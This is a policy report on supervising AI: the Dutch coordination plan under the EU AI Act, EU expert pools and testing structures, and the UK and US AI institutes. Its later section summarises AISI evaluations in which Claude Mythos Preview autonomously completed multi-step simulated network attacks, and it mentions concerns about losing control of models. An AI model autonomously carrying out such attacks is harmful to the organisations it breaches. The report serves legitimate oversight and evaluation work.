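The EU AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, which check whether systems on the market comply and can act against those that do not. The Dutch government asked the AP's directorate and the RDI to consult the other supervisors and advise on how to divide the work.

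In early advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (2023) suggested two lines of coordination, one for product safety and one for fundamental rights and other public values. They saw a possible role for the Rijksinspectie on the product side. The supervisor responsible for a system would still take the lead in using its powers. A year later, they sent the government their final advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024).

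The Dutch government took more than 17 months to respond with a draft law. Its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), dated 20 April, says the government adopted most of the advice and proposed ten market surveillance authorities, with the RDI as the central contact point and the RDI and the AP as joint coordinators.

| Field | Planned supervisor |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, biometrics, public benefits, policing, migration | AP |
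| High-risk uses by financial institutions, such as credit scoring | AFM and the central bank |
| Medical devices | Health and youth care inspectorate |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate, depending on the field |
| Radio equipment | RDI |
| Other products, such as toys, lifts and machinery | Product safety authority, labour inspectorate or transport inspectorate |
| AI used by the courts | Procurator general at the Supreme Court, or the head of the Council of State's judicial division |
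| Banned practices | AP, except that the AFM covers manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini | European Commission |

Under this plan, a Dutch version of the savings chatbot would still have several supervisors. The AFM would check whether the firm used the chatbot to manipulate customers, and the AP would check whether the firm could lawfully use customers' bank transactions. Both authorities would enforce the rule that people must know they are talking to a machine, each for the firms assigned to it by ministerial regulation. The Commission would supervise the general-purpose model underlying the chatbot.

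Where possible, the government wanted companies to deal with supervisors they already knew. It gave most of the remaining fields to the AP, because otherwise several supervisors would each have had to build new expertise in AI and market surveillance. This reduces the number of experts needed, much as a pool does. The education inspectorate, for example, does not need its own team to examine software that grades pupils, since the AP will supervise such systems under the Act.

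The AP will still need people who understand schools, so the government expects it to make agreements with sector regulators. Sector knowledge may be easier to build at the AP than in a pool, because the same staff could work on education for years.

### Coordination without command

When MPs asked whether the AP could overrule other regulators on algorithms, the state secretary replied in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris* of May 2023 that it could not. Each regulator decides how to use its own powers, and the AP has no casting vote. If an algorithm in healthcare processes personal data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may have the power to act, and they have to agree on how to handle the case.

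The Dutch government's draft law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, keeps this arrangement and makes the AP and the minister of economic affairs responsible for coordinating national supervision. According to the April letter, the RDI will do the minister's share of this work. All the authorities under the Act must sign a public cooperation protocol that includes agreements on interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. The chapter on coordination does not let the AP or the RDI order another authority to open or drop a case or to adopt a particular interpretation.

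The AP also could not demand another supervisor's files. Under the draft, the authorities "may" give each other information obtained in their work under the Act, where a task under the Act requires it. This would be an improvement for regulators that want to share, because it gives them an information gateway, a legal basis for passing on confidential material. But a supervisor could withhold its evidence without breaching this provision.

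The AP has no inspection powers as coordinator, so it can test a system in another supervisor's field only as data protection authority. In that role, it can investigate any system that processes personal data, including those in hospitals and banks, but only for compliance with data protection law.

The draft would give the AP a third role, as market surveillance authority, with stronger powers in a narrower field. For instance, its inspectors could use a false identity to gain access to an AI system if their task required it, and would then have to write a report on what they did. They could pose as job applicants to test a recruitment system, but could not use this power to check the safety of software that reads medical scans, because the health inspectorate supervises medical devices.

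A coordinator can still influence other supervisors without the power to give them orders. If the AP finds the same fault in recruitment software and in software for grading pupils, it can warn other supervisors to look for it and publish the warning, which makes it awkward for them to do nothing. This works best when they have staff who can follow up. A small inspectorate may agree with the warning but have nobody who can test the software.

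### A clause for sharing experts

To address this problem, the draft law gives the AP and the minister the task of helping other market surveillance authorities develop expertise and suitable infrastructure. The AP and the minister may also develop these themselves and share them with the other authorities. In 2022 the experts had shown little interest in a coordinator that supplied technical facilities, but four years later the government proposed a law that would allow the coordinator to do so.

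If the AP and the RDI use the provision fully, the Netherlands would have something close to a shared technical unit, perhaps building on the RDI's laboratory. But the law would allow them to lend out experts, not require it. It does not say how many experts they must have or who gets help first, although the minister may add rules later. The AP would also need the same experts for its own large caseload, so an inspectorate that has asked for help with lifts may have to wait if a recruitment scandal breaks.

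The plans for a Dutch AI sandbox reflect the same concern about capacity. The authorities would set it up together, but each could cap the capacity it contributes and turn away applications beyond that limit.

The AP would also have to separate its AI Act staff from its other work, including data protection. One board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could not make decisions under the Act without that member's vote. The separation would not apply to units that support all of the AP's tasks. A team of testers might qualify as such a unit, in which case the AP would not need to hire a second team.

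### Slow progress and the government's answer

On 16 March 2026 the AP publicly urged the new government to speed up implementation of the AI Act. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) quotes it as "concerned about the lack of progress" in designing supervision, developing standards, registering government algorithms and making incidents visible. *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, adds that the AP warned of unsafe and discriminatory algorithms at a time when effective enforcement was not always possible.

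Five weeks later, in the April letter, the government wrote that it had chosen to design the system carefully and had accepted that the Dutch law would probably come into force later than the AI Act requires. It pointed out that the Act's obligations apply directly to companies, even without a Dutch law, and that EU negotiations would probably postpone some of them.

Until the Dutch law implementing the AI Act takes effect, the planned authorities do not have their new powers, so a company can have a duty under the Act that no Dutch market surveillance authority can yet enforce. Under older laws, the AP can still act on unlawful uses of personal data, and the competition authority can act on algorithms that mislead consumers.

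The letter also left funding for the new tasks undecided. The authorities were still working out the costs, and the government said it might provide extra money or ask them to shift some from existing work. The coordination budget was never meant to pay for enforcing the AI Act. *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022), a study of options for the original task, described it as separate from any future AI authority.

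MPs from five parties questioned the plan in *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a set of written questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The right-wing party JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination and who would settle disputes when responsibilities overlapped. The liberal party D66 asked whether the authorities had enough technical expertise and whether the coordinators could draw up joint enforcement frameworks. The Christian Democrats asked how the government would avoid giving regulators tasks without the money or specialists to carry them out.

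In June 2026 the supervisors were still assessing whether the draft bill was workable. The AFM sent its assessment, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), to the finance minister on 11 June. The government then still had to revise the bill, obtain advice from the Council of State and secure all the funding before submitting the bill to parliament, where both houses must approve it.

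### Evaluations of the coordinator

There seems to be no published evaluation of the coordination directorate. A committee led by Paul Schnabel reviewed the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) as a whole for 2018 to 2024, a period that includes the directorate's first two years. In its press release on the review, *Evaluation of AP completed* (2025), the AP stressed the need to balance explaining the rules with enforcing them, and did not mention coordination. The Dutch Court of Audit has tested individual government algorithms, but those tests did not examine the coordinator's work.

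The best evidence in the directorate's favour is probably the advice on the AI Act. Many supervisors helped draw it up, including some with much to gain or lose, and the government based its bill on it. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, told Security Management that the government had adopted the advice almost entirely.

The AP and the RDI also had an interest in the outcome, since the bill makes them joint coordinators and gives the AP a large share of the new work. The advice dealt only with who should supervise what, so it is weak evidence that the directorate helps other regulators examine an algorithm.

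## What expert help does the EU offer national AI authorities?

Like the Netherlands, other countries need AI experts for many supervisors. The AI Act lets each member state appoint one or more market surveillance authorities, and many are dividing the work among several. Ireland has designated about 15 bodies, according to Euronews (2025). According to an overview by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a Latvian ministry has suggested 12 to 14, while Cyprus has given the whole job to its communications commissioner.

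According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines. They can demand source code even if none of their staff can read it. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

If each of the 27 member states had eight authorities and each authority hired two machine-learning specialists (figures chosen for illustration), the EU would need 432 specialists. The authorities would compete for them with one another and with the companies they supervise.

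Four articles of the Act bear on this shortage. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the table reflects the amended text.

| Provision | Who can use it | Who pays | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 70: duty to resource authorities | Each state's own authorities | The state | In force since August 2025, with no minimum budget or headcount |
| Article 68: scientific panel | Mainly the Commission's AI Office | The Commission | Members appointed in June 2026; special meeting in October |
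| Article 69: national access to the panel's experts | Member states, through the AI Office | The state may have to | No publicly known request |
| Article 84: testing support structures | National authorities, the Commission and the AI Board, where member states meet | Article 84 does not say | No publicly known designation |

### A duty to fund the authorities

*Art. 70 AI Act* requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. The permanent staff must between them understand AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. This is a demanding requirement for a small inspectorate, and the Act does not specify how many staff are enough.

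Every two years, each state reports to the Commission on its authorities' resources and whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can make recommendations. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but it would find it harder to prove that an existing authority has too few engineers.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, left this duty unchanged. It promised adequate resources for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and gave national authorities more time instead. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that states had been slow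 to set up their authorities, and the delay makes missing the deadline for doing so matter less.

### How an authority borrows from the panel

The scientific panel is the EU's expert pool. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and most work in academia. They may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

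*Article 69* lets member states call on these experts for their own enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. If a national medical regulator doubts a company's test results for software that reads scans, for example, it must apply to the AI Office rather than contact the panel directly. Its request must state what help it wants and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office can keep asking for more information until it considers the request complete, and then has two weeks to decide. It also weighs how busy the panel is and whether other states would still get their share of its help.

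If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints three experts, one to lead the work and two to contribute. If the Office refuses, it must give reasons. The regulation sets no deadline for the experts' answer and leaves timing to the panel's rules of procedure.

The panel's 60 experts can form 20 teams of three, so the panel could not serve all 27 member states at once even if every expert were free. The AI Office decides who gets help and is also the panel's main client, so national authorities may have to wait behind it.

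The price of the experts' help was unclear for more than a year. The original Article 69 said that states might have to pay fees but left the details to the implementing regulation, which contained no fee schedule. Under the 2026 amendment, any fee must match what the Commission pays the experts. At an assumed €500 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €15,000, far less than employing a permanent specialist. But the authority would still need someone who could write a convincing request and use the answer.

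### Whether the panel has the right experts

The panel's expertise suits the AI Office better than it suits most national authorities. The European Commission (2025) called for applicants who could support enforcement on general-purpose models and systems. The fields the European Commission now lists for the panel include testing what such models can do, cyberattacks, and measuring computing power. These experts could tell the medical regulator whether the company had designed its tests properly, but they may be less able to judge what errors mean for patients.

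This results more from the first round of recruitment than from the law. The implementing regulation allows for experts in applied sectors, so the Commission could look for some when the current terms end in 2028. But the regulation also caps the panel at 60 members, so each expert in medical devices or credit scoring would take a place from an expert in frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day.

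The panel's best-documented work so far concerns those models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists no request from a national authority. Two weeks later, the panel's leaders attended an AI Board meeting where states compared their experience of market surveillance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

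I don't read much into the lack of requests. The panel was only five months old, many states had no authority that could send one, and the high-risk rules were still a year away. 2028 will be a better test, because authorities should have real cases by then.

### Help in the other direction

The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office appoint experts, auditors and whole investigative teams from national authorities, if the authority concerned agrees. The AI Office may well use this power, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It could ask for an engineer from an authority that has only two good ones. National authorities must also help the AI Office with inspections on their territory.

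The AI Office relieves national authorities of some supervision. It now has sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. If a model developer launched its own savings chatbot, the AI Office would normally supervise it. If a bank built one on another company's model, the national financial supervisor would be responsible for it and would need someone to test it.

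A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The authority avoids the cost of an investigation but may wait up to four months to learn whether there will be one.

### Testing support structures

Article 84 comes closest to a shared laboratory. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate "one or more Union AI testing support structures". They would take on the tasks that EU product law gives to the Union's testing facilities, which are to test products for authorities and develop new methods of analysis. They would also give market surveillance authorities independent technical advice on request. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support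 Structures*, describes the aim as reinforcing member states' capacities.

Three professors from the panel can advise the medical regulator on how to test the scan reader, but the regulator still needs computers, suitable scans and people to run the test. A testing structure could supply all three. It could also keep the test and rerun it when another country asks, which would save the most work where several states have the same product on their markets.

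The Commission does not seem to have designated a structure under Article 84 yet. The delay is short so far, because the article has applied only since August 2026, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. But the Commission has only about a year to designate a laboratory if it is to be useful when the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, because the laboratory will then have to hire people and obtain data. Funding is also unsettled. Article 84 contains no fee rule of its own, while general product law provides for payment for testing work and allows the EU to fund it.

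Training has moved faster. The EU has funded a project in which the Dutch inspectorate RDI and UNESCO help authorities build the skills to supervise AI. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) grew out of a meeting of supervisors and researchers in Paris in May 2025. Participants said that peer networks, including a European working group of AI authorities, had helped authorities get ready sooner. However, they were judging networks they belong to, and authorities that are new to AI supervision can share only what they have already learned.

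### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission has run its own shared technical team, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), since 2023. ECAT helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and works mainly from Seville. Its few dozen staff include data scientists, engineers and social scientists. They study how the largest platforms rank and recommend content, and examine the platforms' reports on their own risks. A separate Commission department opens the cases and prepares the fines.

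The Commission's investigation of the social network X shows why an enforcer wants such a team. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and for access to some of its technical interfaces, so that it could study how posts spread. Lawyers could read the documents, but using the interfaces takes people who can collect and analyse the data. The Commission announced these steps as its own, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the case rests on ECAT's work.

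ECAT differs from the scientific panel mainly in having permanent staff. They can study the same few platforms for years, and enforcers don't have to justify each question in a formal request. The panel's members have other jobs and come together for single tasks. A testing structure under Article 84 could also have permanent staff, but it would serve authorities in 27 countries, while ECAT has essentially one client, so it would need a rule for deciding whose tests to run first.

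The Joint Research Centre also runs the panel's secretariat with the AI Office, so the panel could fairly easily learn from ECAT's experience of examining platforms.

### Spain's agency and Germany's competence centre

Some states have tried to solve the problem nationally by concentrating their expertise. Spain set up the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) in 2023, before the AI Act passed. AESIA is an autonomous agency under the digital ministry. It acts as a market surveillance authority and as Spain's single point of contact for the Commission and other states. Sector regulators also take part in supervision. In June 2026, the law that would complete this arrangement was still a draft.

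Germany chose an existing regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which oversees telecoms, energy, post and railways. Under a draft law that the cabinet adopted in February 2026, the agency would become the main market surveillance authority and approve the private bodies that certify AI products. It would also house a coordination and competence centre to help other German authorities with difficult AI questions and encourage them to interpret the Act in the same way. As of June, the bill still had to pass both houses of parliament.

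| | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Body | New agency for AI only | Existing regulator of several industries |
| Own powers | Market surveillance | Market surveillance and approval of certification bodies, once the law passes |
| Other supervisors | Keep a role in their sectors | Keep a role in their sectors |
| Service to them | Point of contact | Point of contact, plus a centre meant to give expert help |

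Being a point of contact is mostly clerical work. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* lists tasks such as collecting other authorities' contact details, passing on information from the AI Office and meeting reporting duties. These tasks don't help inspectors with testing, but the competence centre could, so the German plan is the closer of the two to a shared technical unit. The Dutch bill's clause on sharing experts is similar.

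A new agency has to start from nothing, but nobody can reassign its AI staff to an energy crisis. The Bundesnetzagentur already has lawyers, inspectors and offices, but the competence centre will have to compete with the regulator's other duties for money and attention. Like the Dutch AP, the Bundesnetzagentur would also need its experts for its own cases. The Future of Life Institute's overview gives no staff numbers for either body, so one can compare their designs but not their capacity.

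### How many authorities exist

As of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority (the body that approves certifiers), according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, had made partial progress, such as publishing a draft law. Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

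In spring 2026 the Commission listed points of contact for eight states, marking three of them as awaiting final adoption. Its list did not include Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although the Institute counts all four as complete. The Institute looks for a national decision, while the Commission relies on what states have notified.

Denmark's status is disputed. The Institute cites a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that makes the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating authority. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. Both could be right if the law covers only some of the Act's rules, but then "complete" overstates Denmark's progress. The total may also have risen since June. Poland's lower house had passed its AI bill six days before the count,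 and Greece expected to publish a draft law that month.

All 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, which was easier because those bodies already existed. Under the 2026 amendments, such a body requests an AI provider's documents from the market surveillance authority. In the six states without such an authority, the body would have had to rely on whatever powers other laws gave it.

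These counts don't cover staffing. A law can designate an authority before that authority has hired anyone who can test a model. Under Article 70, states must report their authorities' resources to the Commission. These reports should show how many specialists each authority has, and the next ones are due by August 2027.

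## What do government AI institutes do for regulators?

Britain and the United States already employ the kind of people the EU's new authorities want to hire, at government AI institutes that test and research advanced models but usually can't issue orders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many people as the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had in July 2026. But AISI and its smaller American counterpart mostly study threats to national security, which are quite different from the risks of a bank's chatbot or software that reads hospital scans.

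### AISI and CAISI

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests leading models, often before release, and researches ways to make them safer. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report that month, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, which came under strain in September 2026 when the White House asked developers to hold new models back.

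The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal existence of its own. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a prime minister can move it without an act of Parliament. Andy Burnham did so on 22 July 2026. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a notice the UK government published that day, other departments took over DSIT's functions and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department in October.

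The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government drives overall AI strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser to become AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser.

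The gains for regulators are harder to see. Policy on telecoms, media and online safety, which matters most to Ofcom, went to a different department from AISI. The Institute for Government warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. In 2022, regulators told the Turing researchers that they did not want a coordinating unit inside central government, where AISI now sits.

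AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its publications carry the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards.

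CAISI has had a difficult year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's (implying about $80 million). At an assumed $250,000 per employee per year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. One director lasted days in April and the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there.

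| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Tests advanced models and researches safeguards | Tests models for national security risks and helps develop guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Parent | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal status | Directorate of a department, with no power to compel access | Unit of NIST that works through voluntary agreements |

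A House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### From institute to regulator

The simplest way for an institute to share its knowledge with regulators is to publish it. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer restricts access to a dangerous new model in April, a financial regulator can use that estimate to work out that banks have until roughly the autumn before anyone may be able to download a similar one. AISI has also published a large study in the journal *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which could interest any regulator worried about a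 savings chatbot that steers its customers.

CAISI also published results for a while. NIST lists its 2026 evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, as well as joint work with AISI. But by August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. A regulator that depends on published results can't make an institute resume publishing them.

Private briefings are harder to trace because nobody has to announce them. Ministers do hear from AISI. On 30 November, as Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems. There seems to be no public record of AISI privately briefing a sector regulator on a particular model, though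 it would be surprising if it never had.

The joint groups governments have announced mostly connect the institutes with security bodies. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would work with the culture and digital department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, to work out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, names no regulator in that group. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which CDO Magazine describes as a government group focused on AI and national security.

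AISI has a formal research agreement with the developer Google DeepMind, and NIST's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) lists AISI among CAISI's partners. Some of CAISI's agreements give it privileged access to models before and after release and let it share results confidentially.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the closest thing to an agreement that serves other public bodies. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the US government, and CAISI agreed to help it evaluate AI for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies can adopt AI tools. The GSA expects this to avoid duplicated work and lower costs, which are also the benefits regulators could expect from a shared unit. But as a buyer, the GSA can decline to offer a model that does badly, whereas a regulator has to show that a firm broke a rule. Neither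 institute appears to have a published agreement of this kind with a sector regulator.

By contrast, regulators are the intended customers of PEReN, the French data science centre that the Turing study mentioned.

### Inspect

AISI's most practical offer to regulators is probably Inspect, its free, open-source software for running evaluations. A tester writes a task with three parts. The dataset holds the questions, usually with reference answers. The solver determines how the model being tested works on each question, for example by replying once or by taking many steps with tools such as a web browser. The scorer marks the result, either by comparing it with the reference answer or by having a second AI model grade it against written criteria. Inspect runs the task as often as the tester wants and logs every exchange so others can check the marking.

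Suppose the FCA wrote 300 questions about tax-free accounts and pensions for the savings chatbot and ran each one five times. It would get 1,500 marked answers. After the firm's next update, the FCA could rerun the task to see whether the error rate had changed. Without building its own test system, the ICO could add questions to check whether the chatbot reveals one customer's details to another.

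Inspect would not supply the questions or the model answers, which DRCF members had found slow to write. The firm would also have to connect the chatbot to the test software, or the FCA would have to build the connection itself.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, and they think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, assurance firms and developers. They mention no sector regulators among its current users. Some may be using it without public notice, since a regulator can download it without asking anyone. But software alone is little help to an inspectorate with nobody who can program.

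### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 a single model seriously tested the link between AISI and regulators. On 7 April the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. According to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model had found weaknesses that people had overlooked for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave early access to AISI and some large technology companies.

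The AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one kind, capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find and use a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). Before April 2025 no model could complete any expert-level task, but Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in a row across many computers, so AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulation, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus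 4.6.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the exact rate may matter less to a bank than an attacker's ability to try again. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

A real bank might notice the first attempt, but the simulation had no active defenders or common defensive software, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. AISI did not take this as proof that the model is weak at attacking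 such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon overcame that failure. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A regulator that had relied on the first report for reassurance about industrial systems would have been out of date within weeks, even though the product's name had not changed.

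The same report estimated how fast such skills were growing. AISI measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time within a fixed computing budget, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model could handle tasks about six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI could no longer measure them well. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

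### The financial regulators' response

Ministers and financial authorities reacted within days of the announcement. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes the minister, Narayan, calling Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". Narayan added, "We've taken action based on our findings", but the article does not report what the action was.

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury held urgent talks with the NCSC and major banks through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which already existed to help the financial sector withstand disruption. Its members include those four public bodies, the trade association UK Finance, eight of the UK's biggest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers. Computing's list of members does not include AISI. Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank of England's risk chief, was to chair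 a meeting on Mythos. According to Computing, regulators expected to brief banks, insurers and exchanges on the model's risks later in April.

On 15 May, five and a half weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned in a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They added that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed.

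In the statement, the authorities asked boards and senior managers to understand the risk well enough to set direction, and to reflect it in their spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support. They should also consider whether they have the right insurance. Firms should be able to sort and fix large numbers of software flaws faster and more often, using automation where appropriate, without letting hasty repairs cause disruption. They should know which outside suppliers and open-source software they depend on. The authorities also asked firms to have strong controls on access to networks and data and to be able to recover quickly, and suggested that they consider AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks.

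The authorities acknowledged in a closing note that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations" and brought existing messages together. They referred firms to the NCSC, to the resilience group's webinar of 14 May and to guidance on cyber resilience from October 2025, about six months before Mythos. Two weeks after the statement, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the FCA did not intend to regulate AI in the sector because the technology was moving so fast.

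The statement does not mention AISI or its tests, so it is hard to tell how much either influenced it. AISI had also advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, but the NCSC would have given that advice anyway. AISI's result was not needed to raise the alarm either, since the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned the heads of large banks in the same month.

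AISI's less visible contribution was probably to give British authorities an independent measurement of what Mythos could do, with its limits clearly stated. Without AISI, they would have had to take Anthropic's word or wait until they could test the model themselves. AISI says that it tracks cyber progress to inform governments and then works with organisations such as the NCSC, which advise businesses. The financial regulators' response fits that route, since it involved the NCSC directly and AISI only indirectly.

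### What the regulators still lacked

The Bank of England needed to know what would happen if Mythos were used to attack a large bank, with security staff on duty around the clock, payment systems that cannot stop for repairs, old software that few people still understand, and suppliers that also serve its competitors. AISI's published tests did not cover this. Success in a simulation of a small, undefended network may overstate the danger to a well-run bank, and a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about how many customers would lose access to their money, or for how long.

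AISI plans to add defenders, monitoring and live incident response to its simulations. That will make them more realistic for every sector, but a test for finance would also need people who know how a bank works.

The regulators also lacked information about the model. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier models while a growing number of financial firms were gaining access to Mythos. Some banks could therefore study the model directly while their supervisors were still asking about it. A supervisor would want to know which version a bank has, what safeguards the developer has added and when the next version is due. AISI may know some of this through its agreements with developers, but it may not be allowed to share it.

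Planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help. Narayan said they would cover how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. As one industry representative told Muncaster, much will depend on which organisations the duty covers and what counts as an incident.

AISI is also likely to be most useful to a regulator on cyber security. Its work does not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", according to the statement to UK Parliament when the technology secretary renamed the institute in early 2025. A regulator investigating whether a recruitment tool rejects older applicants, or whether a scan reader works less well on darker skin, would get little from AISI's existing tests. The tests would also be little help with most questions about the savings chatbot. AISI may well have tested the chatbot's underlying model, but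 for its ability to help attackers rather than its knowledge of ISA limits.

### Should the institutes do more for regulators?

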